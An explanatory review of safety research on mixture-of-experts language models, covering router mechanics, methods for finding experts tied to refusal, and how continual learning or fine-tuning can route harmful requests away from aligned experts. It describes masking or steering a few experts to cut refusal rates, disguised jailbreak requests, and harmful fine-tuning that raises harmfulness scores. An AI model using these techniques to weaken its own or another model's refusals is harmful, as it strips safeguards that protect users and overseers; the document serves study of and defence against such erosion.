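# Safety-relevant experts and routing changes in mixture-of-experts models that keep learning

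## How does a mixture-of-experts model choose its experts, and what changes when it keeps learning?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which many layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. Many of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, use this design. It lets developers add parameters, the trained numbers that make up a model, without proportionally increasing the computation for each word. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) trace the design to work by Shazeer and colleagues in 2017.

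A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them to run for each token.

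### One layer, step by step

Call $h$ the hidden state, meaning the vector that represents the token when it arrives at the MoE layer. The router is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $N$ experts. Multiplying the two gives one score per expert:

$$r = Wh, \qquad r \in \mathbb{R}^N$$

An expert scores high when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as that expert's row of $W$. Under top-k routing, only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. Call that set $S(h)$. A softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts the selected scores into weights, and the layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

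$$g_i(h) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S(h)} e^{r_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is the feed-forward network of expert $i$. The model adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the result to the next layer. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the same sequence for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. That model's router also adds a learned offset to each expert's score.

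Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router scores a token 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.3 for C and −0.5 for D. A and B have the two highest scores, so they run. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, A gets the weight 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 0.62 and B gets 0.38. The output is 0.62 times A's result plus 0.38 times B's. C and D contribute nothing, and C would still contribute nothing if its score were 1.4. A small change in scores near the cutoff can therefore swap one expert for another.

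Models differ on whether they renormalise the selected weights, which means rescaling them to sum to one. Some apply the softmax to all the experts, then discard those outside the top $k$ without rescaling the rest. In the example, A would keep a weight of 0.53 and B 0.32, and the remaining weight of about 0.14, which belonged to C and D, would be discarded. Tao and colleagues compared public implementations and found that Mixtral and Qwen3.5 renormalise the weights, while OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2-MoE do not.

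Renormalising the router's weights can affect the results of experiments that remove experts. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, deleted a quarter, half or three quarters of the experts from several models and let the routers choose among the rest. On OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had been trained without renormalisation, rescaling the remaining experts' router weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points compared with leaving them at their trained scale. Researchers face the same choice when they use masking, which bars chosen experts from selection without changing the model's parameters, to find out what depends on those experts. Part of the damage after masking may come from the new scale rather than from the missing experts.

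### Shared experts, and the size of current models

Some MoE layers also contain a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides. Its output joins the sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, E_i(h) + s(h)\, E_{\text{shared}}(h)$$

The factor $s(h)$ is 1 in DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen's models with shared experts learn it from data. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that shared experts serve many tasks, while routed experts are reserved for particular situations. This difference between shared and routed experts matters for safety because no change in routing can cut a token off from a shared expert. If a model's refusals depended mainly on its shared experts and attention layers, a change in routing would harm those refusals less.

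Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts. Qwen lists 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in all, and 8 experts in each layer process each token. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), a token uses 3.3 billion of the base version's 30.5 billion parameters. This share is larger than 8 in 128 because attention and the other common parts run for every token.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger open model, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per MoE layer, with 16 selected per token (Kimi, 2026). The model card also lists two shared experts and 104 billion active parameters. The router differs slightly from the formula above. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), it maps each score into the range from 0 to 1 and adds a correction specific to each expert before picking the top 16. It then computes the weights from the uncorrected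 scores, so the correction can change which experts run but is not part of their weights.

The table compares these two with three smaller models that researchers often use for safety experiments. The figures for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from Ali and colleagues, and *Ban&Pick* (2025) documents the renormalisation in Qwen3.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token (k) | Shared experts | Renormalises? |
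|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | yes |

The model chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, rather than once for the whole request. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, a 20-token request therefore involves 960 selections, each of 8 experts out of 128. A harmful request "reaches" an expert if that expert is among the top $k$ for at least some tokens in the request or the answer. Studies differ on which tokens they count.

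### How developers train refusal and how researchers score it

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests consistently. To add refusals, developers typically fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on harmful requests paired with answers that decline. Many then train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The result is an aligned model, and its experts after this training are called "aligned experts". Among the experts, a token's training signal updates only those that processed it. Refusal training therefore mostly changes the experts that the router chooses for harmful requests at that time, together with the attention layers and the router if developers train those too.

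Two measures recur in the literature, the refusal rate and the harmfulness score. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model declines. *SAFEX* (2025) uses it in reporting that some experts matter far more to safety than most. Masking 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the refusal rate by 22%. The harmfulness score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful requests that a judge model classifies as unsafe. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave each model the harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used Llama-Guard-4-12B to classify the replies. The aligned OLMoE scored 0, but it scored 62 after fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples.

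A model's refusal rate can fall without its harmfulness score rising. If a model answers a dangerous question with gibberish, it has not refused, but a judge may well find nothing unsafe in the reply. This can happen in MoE experiments because removing or retraining experts can damage a model's general competence as well as its refusals. A falling refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a rising harmfulness score. Both measures depend on the choice of test requests and on the accuracy of the human or automated judge.

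### Learning in sequence

Continual learning means training a model on new tasks or data in sequence while trying to keep what it learned before. A company might teach its model contract law in spring, a new programming language in summer and its own product manuals in autumn, without the cost of retraining on everything each time. The long-standing problem is forgetting, which happens when training on a new task changes weights that older tasks also rely on, so performance on those tasks falls. Researchers usually measure forgetting as the drop in an old task's score between the end of training on that task and some later point.

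A model can forget how to refuse harmful requests even when the new data is harmless. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three MoE models on 5,500 samples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, the models' harmfulness scores rose, though much less than when the data included harmful examples. A developer who checked only accuracy on earlier tasks would not notice this change.

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to freeze some of the weights, so that training doesn't update them. In an MoE model, developers can freeze individual experts, all the experts, the router, the attention layers, or any combination. Freezing every weight would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning, so some weights have to remain trainable.

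LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to provide that something. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With $B$ of size 2,048 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 2,048, training adjusts only 32,768 numbers, less than 1% of that. The model's behaviour can still become unsafe while $W_0$ stays fixed, because the model computes with the sum $W'$. The fine-tuning that took OLMoE from 0 to 62 was LoRA fine-tuning. The effect depends on which layers receive the additions. Additions to an expert change what that expert does. If only the attention layers receive them, every expert keeps its function, but the later routers and experts receive different hidden states.

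Expert expansion instead adds new experts to an existing MoE model to learn new tasks. The router then needs a row of $W$ for each new expert and computes more scores. Developers can freeze the old experts and train only the new ones, though published methods vary in how they create the new experts and what else they leave trainable. Freezing is meant to preserve old abilities, since training can't overwrite the old experts. But $k$ normally stays the same, so a new expert can only run for a token by taking another expert's place.

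We therefore distinguish two kinds of change during training. Expert drift is a change in an expert's weights, and so in its function. Routing drift is a change in which experts the same input reaches. It can occur even if the router's weights $W$ stay fixed, because the scores $Wh$ also depend on $h$. Freezing an expert prevents expert drift for that expert, but does not guarantee that the same tokens will keep reaching it.

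In the layer formula, an expert outside $S(h)$ contributes nothing to the sum, however well it would have handled the token. An expert can therefore stop affecting a request when the router no longer selects it, even if its weights haven't changed. Can a model that learns by adding or retraining experts stop refusing harmful requests because they are routed away from its aligned experts, even though those experts are intact?

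## How do researchers find the experts that refusal depends on?

To check whether harmful requests still reach a model's aligned experts, researchers first have to know which experts matter for refusal. Each expert's function emerges during training rather than being assigned by developers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Researchers usually search in two steps. They run the model on two kinds of text and count how often the router selects each expert on each kind. Then they interfere with the experts that stand out, often by masking them, and measure whether the model refuses less. They need the second step to show that refusal depends on an expert, because the counts only show a correlation between the expert and a kind of text.

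The counting step predates its use in safety research. *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs* (2024) compared how often each expert was active in two contrasting scenarios and called those that were much more active in one of them "core experts". The comparison is meant to filter out experts that are often active on any text.

### How SAFEX selects experts

In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues at Shenzhen University and ByteDance applied this kind of comparison to refusal. They assembled three sets of requests. The first contains plain harmful requests, sampled evenly across categories such as fraud. The second contains jailbreak versions of the same requests, which are disguised, for instance by paraphrasing or a change of context, to make the model more likely to answer. The third contains harmless requests.

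For each set $X$, the team estimated how likely each expert $e$ in layer $l$ is to be active:

$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbb{1}\left[e_{l,t}^{(i)} = e\right]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $T_i$ is the number of tokens counted for request $i$, and $e_{l,t}^{(i)}$ is the expert that ran at token $t$. The bracket is 1 when that expert is $e$ and 0 otherwise. An expert that ran for 300 of 1,000 tokens therefore gets 0.3.

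A ranking based on one sample of requests may partly reflect the requests that happened to be in it. The team therefore drew $K$ samples from each set, ranked the experts separately in each sample, and kept only those that made the top of the list every time:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}^{(k)}(X)$$

This left one list of consistently active experts for each set. The team then defined two groups by comparing the lists for plain and disguised harmful requests:

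$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{id}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{plain}) \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{disguised}), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{ctrl}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{plain}) \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(\text{disguised})$$

The "identification" experts are active on both plain and disguised harmful requests, and the team hypothesised that they recognise harmful content. The "control" experts are on the list for plain requests but not for disguised ones. Since the model usually refuses plain requests and often answers disguised ones, the team inferred that the control experts help produce the refusal.

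That inference is reasonable, but the formulas would also pick out experts that have little to do with harm, because neither formula uses the harmless set. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the team reports that activation on harmless requests resembled activation on plain harmful ones. An identification expert could therefore be active on nearly all text, and a control expert could handle short, direct requests of any kind. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) supports this concern. In each of the five MoE models studied, four to seven of the ten most-used experts for harmful prompts were also among the ten most-used for harmless prompts.

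The disguised set also represents failed refusals imperfectly, because Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused 45.2% of the disguised requests, and the three other models tested refused between 47% and 52.4%. An expert that helps the model refuse could be active on those refusals, rank high on the disguised set, and be classed as an identification expert.

Requiring agreement across repeated samples can also make the subtraction misclassify experts. Suppose the team draws ten samples from each set, and an expert ranks high in all ten plain samples and nine of the disguised ones. It makes the plain list but misses the disguised list, so the subtraction classes it as a control expert, even though it is almost equally consistent on both. The agreement requirement keeps some experts off the plain list, but it also shortens the disguised list, so the subtraction removes fewer experts.

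### Testing the two groups

*SAFEX* tested the identification experts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The team averaged an expert's output over the tokens of a request and trained a probe to predict from that average whether the request was harmful. As a baseline, they did the same for five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The probes on the identification experts had higher accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall).

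A simple classifier can detect harmfulness from the outputs of identification experts, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to refuse. The hidden state may already contain the information before the expert runs, and the expert may only be passing it along. The random-expert baseline may also be too weak. Identification experts are by definition among the most active, so unless the team ran every expert on every token, the averages for these experts include more tokens and should be less noisy than those for random experts.

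The team masked the control experts, which comes closer to testing cause and effect, and measured the refusal rate on plain harmful requests before and after. The table gives the results, with the unmasked model's refusal rate on disguised requests for comparison.

| Model | Experts masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Share of refusals that remained | Refusal rate on disguised requests, unmasked |
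|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% | 47.0% |

Refusal fell by 20 to 22 percentage points in all four models, although the team masked only the control experts, which make up fewer than 1% of the routed experts in each. Roughly three quarters of the refusals remained in every model, so the control experts account for only part of refusal. The rest must come from other experts, the attention layers, or the experts that the router selects in place of the masked ones.

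Two of the models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, have shared experts, which were not masked. Refusal rates still fell about as much in these two models as in the other two, so shared experts did not appear to protect refusal in this test. The evidence is weak because there were only four models and the number of masked experts differed between them.

Disguising the requests lowered refusal more than masking did, by 48.4 points compared with 22 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If disguises worked only by moving tokens away from these 12 experts, the two drops should have been closer. Either the list leaves out other experts that matter, or disguises also work in ways unrelated to which experts run.

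The team also compared MoE models with dense ones. Disguises lowered refusal by only 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B, and the team attributes the larger fall in the MoE model to its dependence on a few experts. The comparison can't establish that cause, because the MoE model also uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as the dense model, and that alone may make it easier to fool.

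Another limitation is that the masking results count refusals rather than harmful answers, so some of the lost refusals could have been replaced by confused or irrelevant replies. The team also masked each group of control experts together, so the table doesn't show whether refusal depends on all 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B or mostly on one or two of them.

### Would masking any twelve experts have done the same?

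Removing any part of a network can damage its behaviour, so a masking test needs a control that masks the same number of other experts. The June 2025 version of *SAFEX* uses random experts as a baseline for the probes but not for the masking. The team's summary for the NeurIPS conference mentions random experts only for the probes.

*SafeEvo* (2026) shows how much a random control can matter, although it concerns dense models. Removing about 10,000 selected entries from the feed-forward layers of Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its refusal rate from 61.0% to 0.6%. Removing an equal number at random lowered it to 22.6%. Without the random control, a reader would have attributed the whole fall to the selected entries, even though random removal produced more than half of it. In a Mistral model, however, random removal raised the refusal rate from 35.9% to 42.1%.

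One result in *SAFEX* partly fills the gap. When the team ranked experts from a single count instead of sampling repeatedly, they got a different list of 15 control experts for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Masking those lowered refusal from 93.6% to 86.6%, a fall of 7 points instead of 22. So masking a dozen or so frequently used experts isn't enough by itself to cause the larger fall, and the choice of experts matters. This is only one comparison in one model, though, and it doesn't show how much the effect would vary across random sets. The result is also sensitive to the selection procedure, since the two lists used the same formulas and differed only in the sampling, but their effects differed by a factor of three.

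A fair comparison should also mask experts that are about as active as the control experts, which are among the most active in the model. Most of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B run for few tokens in any given request, so masking 12 of those would change little.

Siddiky and colleagues ran a similar test. They masked random sets of experts that together handled up to about 5% of the routing for harmful prompts, repeated each draw ten times, and labelled the answers by hand. In DeepSeek-MoE, masking random sets at the 5% level lowered the number of refusals by an average of 5.6%. Masking the five control experts in *SAFEX* lowered it by 24% in what appears to be the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and scored refusal differently, but it makes it unlikely that general damage explains most of the 24% drop.

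Their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are less encouraging. They ranked experts by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones and masked the top ten. Refusals fell only from 94 to 90 out of 100. They used neither disguised requests nor repeated sampling to choose the experts, so this is not a failed replication. But the result suggests that the 22-point fall depends on how *SAFEX* chose its experts or its test requests. An independent repetition with the original procedure would be valuable.

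### What masking changes besides the masked expert

Even with a good control, masking an expert also changes which other experts run and how much weight they get. In the earlier four-expert layer, A and B run with weights of 0.62 and 0.38, while C and D stay idle. If a researcher masks A, C runs in its place with a weight of 0.23, and B's weight roughly doubles to 0.77. If the model then answers a request that it used to refuse, the cause could be the loss of A, the addition of C, or the increase in B's weight.

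Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, tested how much the method of disabling experts matters. They disabled the same sets of experts in several ways and recorded perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). With half its experts disabled and no replacements allowed, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 17.2 when the remaining experts kept their original weights, and 258,622 when the researchers rescaled those weights to sum to one.

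Letting other experts fill the places of removed ones can help or hurt. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity was 45.2 with replacements, which is worse than with the places left empty. In OLMoE, perplexity was lower with replacements (233) than without them (799). A replacement expert receives tokens that the router would normally have sent elsewhere, so its output may be useful or closer to noise.

These figures come from disabling half of a model's experts, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure refusal. *SAFEX* masked 12 of 6,144 experts and recomputed the weights by the model's usual rule, which avoids the most destructive mismatch. The collapse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is therefore no reason to dismiss the 22-point fall. The fall is still hard to interpret, because it shows that the change to the layer mattered, and losing the masked expert is only part of that change.

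*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) describes a more careful experiment, though it studied topics rather than refusal and promoted experts instead of masking them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found the experts that the router most often selects for religious words, raised those experts' router scores, and measured how much likelier the model became to write such words. As controls, they promoted random experts, experts that are active equally often, and experts whose outputs are equally large. Promoting the religion experts made religious words 3.7 times as likely as promoting equally active experts did, and 6.6 times as likely as promoting experts with equally large outputs.

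The weight given to the experts also mattered. At about the weight a top-ranked expert normally receives, the religion experts raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its usual level. When Athmaram and colleagues gave them only an equal share of the weight, one eighth, the effect disappeared. Which expert runs and how much weight it gets are therefore separate causes, and a masking test changes both at once. A refusal study with the same controls would answer many of the questions that the masking results leave open.

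### Comparing two answers to the same request

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, found behaviour-linked experts in another way, which they call SteerMoE. They kept the request fixed and varied the answer. Each harmful request from a public dataset appeared twice, once followed by a refusal and once followed by an answer that human raters had marked as unsafe. The researchers then counted how often each expert was active on the tokens of each answer and took the difference:

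$$\Delta_i = p_i(\text{refusal}) - p_i(\text{unsafe answer})$$

An expert that is active on 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% of the tokens in unsafe answers gets a score of 0.2. An expert counts as active on a token if it is among the top $k$ for that token. A positive score links an expert to refusing, and a negative score links it to complying.

This design avoids a weakness of comparing plain requests with disguised ones. A disguised request differs from a plain one in length, style and apparent subject, and any of these could change the routing. In SteerMoE, the two versions have identical requests but very different answers. One answer is a stock apology, and the other is a longer text about the harmful subject. An expert could therefore score high because it specialises in polite apologies, even if it has no part in the decision to refuse.

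Fayyaz and colleagues therefore tested whether these experts affect behaviour. They changed how readily the router selected the high-scoring experts, without altering any expert's weights, and tested the models on four sets of harmful requests. Favouring refusal-linked experts raised the share of answers that a judge model classified as safe by up to 20%. Favouring the experts linked to unsafe answers lowered that share by up to 41%. The models' writing stayed about as fluent as before, so the lower scores reflect unsafe answers rather than broken text. The models also continued to comply with harmless requests that merely sounded alarming.

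The main text compares the adjusted models with unadjusted ones but does not report what happens when the same adjustment favours random experts. The comparison therefore shows that changing which experts are selected can change how safely a model responds, but it provides less evidence on whether the scores identify the best experts to change.

### What activation counts miss

The formula in *SAFEX* assumes that exactly one expert runs per token in each layer, but every model in the study selects more than one. Mixtral selects two experts per token, Qwen1.5-MoE four, DeepSeek-MoE six and Qwen3-30B-A3B eight. The paper does not make clear whether the counts include all the selected experts or only the one with the highest score.

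The number of experts researchers count for each token can change the result. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) first counted only the top-scoring expert, and a small number of experts in gpt-oss-20b appeared strongly linked to harmful prompts. But the top-scoring expert in that model received on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so all four contributed almost equally. Counting only the top one had made small differences in score look like specialisation, and the apparent concentration largely disappeared when the researchers counted all four.

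They also tested whether the routing counts could predict which experts would be useful for changing refusal. They intervened on the models' internal vectors, guided either by experts that were much more active on one kind of prompt or by experts picked at random from the rest. Picking experts by their counts worked better than picking them at random in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. In Mixtral, the random experts had a larger average effect with two of the three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). These results don't directly contradict those in *SAFEX*, because this intervention differs from masking, but they do mean that an expert's activity is an unreliable guide to its role in refusal.

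Siddiky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through masking. They compared activation counts with an estimate of how strongly a model's predictions respond to the router weights that select each expert. When the same number of experts were masked, masking those chosen by the estimate lowered refusals more in 24 of 25 comparisons. In OLMoE, masking the experts with the largest activation differences made the model refuse more often at every setting, the opposite of what one would expect if those experts produced its refusals. The answers remained coherent throughout.

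How active an expert is on harmful requests doesn't reliably show how much refusal depends on it. A very active expert may add little that other experts don't also provide. Averaging activity over all tokens still ranks that expert highly, and may miss one that runs for only a few tokens, such as the first word of the answer, but makes the model more likely to refuse. *RASET* (2026) also found that routing mostly follows a request's topic, so some of the activity on harmful requests is unrelated to refusal.

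The selection method may also affect where refusal seems to be located. Fayyaz and colleagues report that the experts most strongly linked to safety cluster in a model's middle layers. In Siddiky and colleagues' comparison, the experts chosen by activation were on average about halfway through the model, while those chosen by the other signal were about two thirds of the way through. The later experts had more effect on refusals, so the clustering in the middle may partly result from counting activations.

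### "Safety-critical" can mean opposite things

The studies also disagree about which experts to call safety-critical. *SAFEX* includes experts that are active when the model refuses, and masking them makes the model less safe. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses the term for experts that are unusually active when a disguised request succeeds, which need repair.

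| Work | What it compares | Which experts it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFEX*, identification group | Plain and disguised harmful requests | Active on both |
| *SAFEX*, control group | Plain and disguised harmful requests | Consistently active only on plain ones |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | A refusal and an unsafe answer to the same request | More active on one answer than on the other, in either direction |
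| Siddiky and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Router weights have more influence on predictions for harmful ones |
| *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* | Routing when disguised requests succeed | Unusually active when the disguise works |

This difference matters in continual learning, where a developer might freeze the experts reported as safety-critical before teaching the model a new task. If those experts support refusal, freezing keeps training from overwriting them, but if they are active when disguised requests succeed, freezing preserves the weakness and prevents later safety training from fixing it.

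It is safer to define a safety-relevant expert by its effect, as one whose removal, replacement or retraining measurably changes how the model responds to harmful requests. This definition covers experts that support refusal and experts that undermine it, so researchers have to state the direction of the effect and the test that revealed it. The control experts in *SAFEX* qualify as a group because masking them changed the refusal rate. The identification experts don't yet qualify based on the probes, which show what information their outputs contain but not whether refusal changes without them.

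## Does refusal depend on where a request is sent or on what the experts do with it?

Masking a few experts makes a model refuse less often, and two accounts of refusal could explain why. On the refusal-expert account, some experts specialise in refusing, and the model declines a harmful request because the router sends it to them. On the topic account, the router sorts requests mainly by subject, so a question about stealing someone's identity reaches mostly the same experts as one about replacing a lost passport. The model refuses the first question because those experts process it differently from the second.

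The two accounts differ on what a developer needs to protect while a model keeps learning. If refusal depends on a few specialised experts, harmful requests must keep reaching them. If it arises in whichever experts handle the subject, a model could stop refusing even when its routing stays the same, because training has changed the experts themselves.

### How the same experts can treat two requests differently

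The router responds to only part of the hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, show that because the scores are simply $Wh$, tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. The simplest version of the argument is an inequality, which they sharpen and check on five models:

$$\|Wh - Wh'\| \le \|W\| \, \|h - h'\|$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states of two tokens, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The reverse does not hold, because very different hidden states can also get the same scores. Suppose two hidden states differ by a vector $d$ for which $Wd = 0$. Then

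$$W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh$$

and the router picks the same experts, with the same weights, for both. But those experts receive $h$ in one case and $h + d$ in the other, so their outputs can differ.

In a simplified example, a hidden state has two numbers, where the first reflects the subject and the second reflects whether the request is harmful. Expert A's row in the router is (1, 0) and expert B's is (−1, 0). A harmless request at (2, −1) and a harmful one at (2, 1) both score 2 for A and −2 for B, so A runs for both. A's network uses both numbers, so it can push the model towards an answer in one case and a refusal in the other. Real hidden states contain far more numbers than a layer has experts, so many directions in them have no effect on the router's scores.

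### Three comparisons of routing

The topic account is therefore possible, and *RASET* reports three experiments that favour it. Each measures how much routing changes when the request changes, and compares this with how much it changes when the model's behaviour or the user's intent changes. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs in full. Both papers come from the same group and use the same measurements, so they count as one piece of evidence.

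The group used two measures. For the first, they took the most heavily used eight experts in each layer for each of two texts and counted how many were the same. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the router's probabilities $p$ and $q$ on the two texts, averaged over tokens and layers:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i)$$

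The size of the reported values implies base-2 logarithms, so the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If a router splits its probability 60–40 between two experts on one text and 40–60 on the other, the divergence is 0.03.

To compare refusing with complying, the group ran the model on each harmful request twice, once with a prepared refusal attached and once with a prepared answer that complied. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests, which varied the request while keeping the behaviour the same.

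| Model | Experts in common (of 8): refusal and compliance, same request | Experts in common (of 8): refusals of different requests | Divergence: same request | Divergence: different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

Routing in all three models depended more on the request than on whether the answer refused it, even though refusals tend to be stock phrases, which might be expected to take similar routes. In Qwen3-30B, though, the size of this difference depends on the measure. The divergence differs by a factor of 26, but the number of experts in common differs by only about half an expert per layer.

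This comparison covers only the answers. A language model processes text from left to right, so the request's tokens take the same routes in both versions, whatever answer follows. If refusal experts affect the output only through their processing of the request, the experiment would not detect them.

**Harmless prompts with and without an instruction to refuse.** The group put the same refusal-inducing prefix before programming tasks and Cherokee–English translation tasks. They then compared routing with and without the prefix, using only the tokens of the original task.

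**Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.** Finally, the group rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, keeping the subject and sentence structure as similar as possible. For example, a request for a plan to hack into a government database became a request for a plan to protect one. The table gives the divergences for this experiment and the one with the refusal prefix.

| Comparison | Divergence |
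|---|---|
| Same task with and without the refusal prefix | 0.0098 and 0.0346 (two tasks) |
| Programming and translation, both with the prefix | 0.3379 |
| Programming and translation, neither with the prefix | 0.4149 |
| Programming and harmful requests | 0.5217 |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.7072 |
| Harmful request and its harmless rewrite | 0.1006 |
| Two random harmful requests | 0.2362 |
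| Two random harmless rewrites | 0.2282 |

Switching between programming and translation changed routing by roughly ten or more times as much as the refusal prefix did. Part of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, since Python functions and Cherokee sentences have little in common. A model that refuses a harmless task on instruction may also work differently from one that refuses because the request is harmful.

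The matched requests are the most relevant test, and they support the topic account less strongly. Changing a request's intent changed routing a little over 40% as much as switching to a random request. Some of that change probably comes from imperfect matching. For example, one pair matches a question about breaking up a marriage with one about courtship, a somewhat different subject. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper prints only seven pairs and reports no spread around the averages.

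*RASET* reports that altering a few experts changed whether models refused, while routing stayed largely the same. On harmful requests, 5.66 of the top eight experts stayed the same on average.

### Does the router really sort by topic?

Other research supports the idea of subject specialists, with qualifications. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe a layer's output as a small selection from a long list of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Java import statements. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, the strength $f$ of an active feature divides exactly among the experts that ran, apart from a constant:

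$$f = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, w \cdot E_i(h) + b$$

Here $w$ is the direction that the autoencoder associates with the feature and $b$ is the constant. An expert's term in the sum is its contribution to the feature.

Many experts specialized in narrow subjects. In layer 30, a language model classified 86.7% of the sampled features driven mainly by one expert as concerning Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. Another expert handled front-end web code, a third handled geometry, and a fourth handled arithmetic and polynomials. But 36 of the layer's 128 experts dealt mainly with aspects of text other than its subject, such as punctuation, document structure or names.

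*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in OLMoE's later layers that perform small operations, such as closing a bracket in a formula, on text about any subject. An expert that makes apologetic wording more likely would fit this pattern, and it could support refusals on every subject without detecting harm.

Wang and colleagues found cases where a text's subject explains little about which experts the model uses. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model processed them. Their routing diverged only when the model began writing its answer to the question. The researchers suggest that hidden states in later layers may reflect the output the model is about to produce rather than the text it has received. If so, an upcoming refusal could affect routing in those layers, and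 averaging over all layers would make the effect look small.

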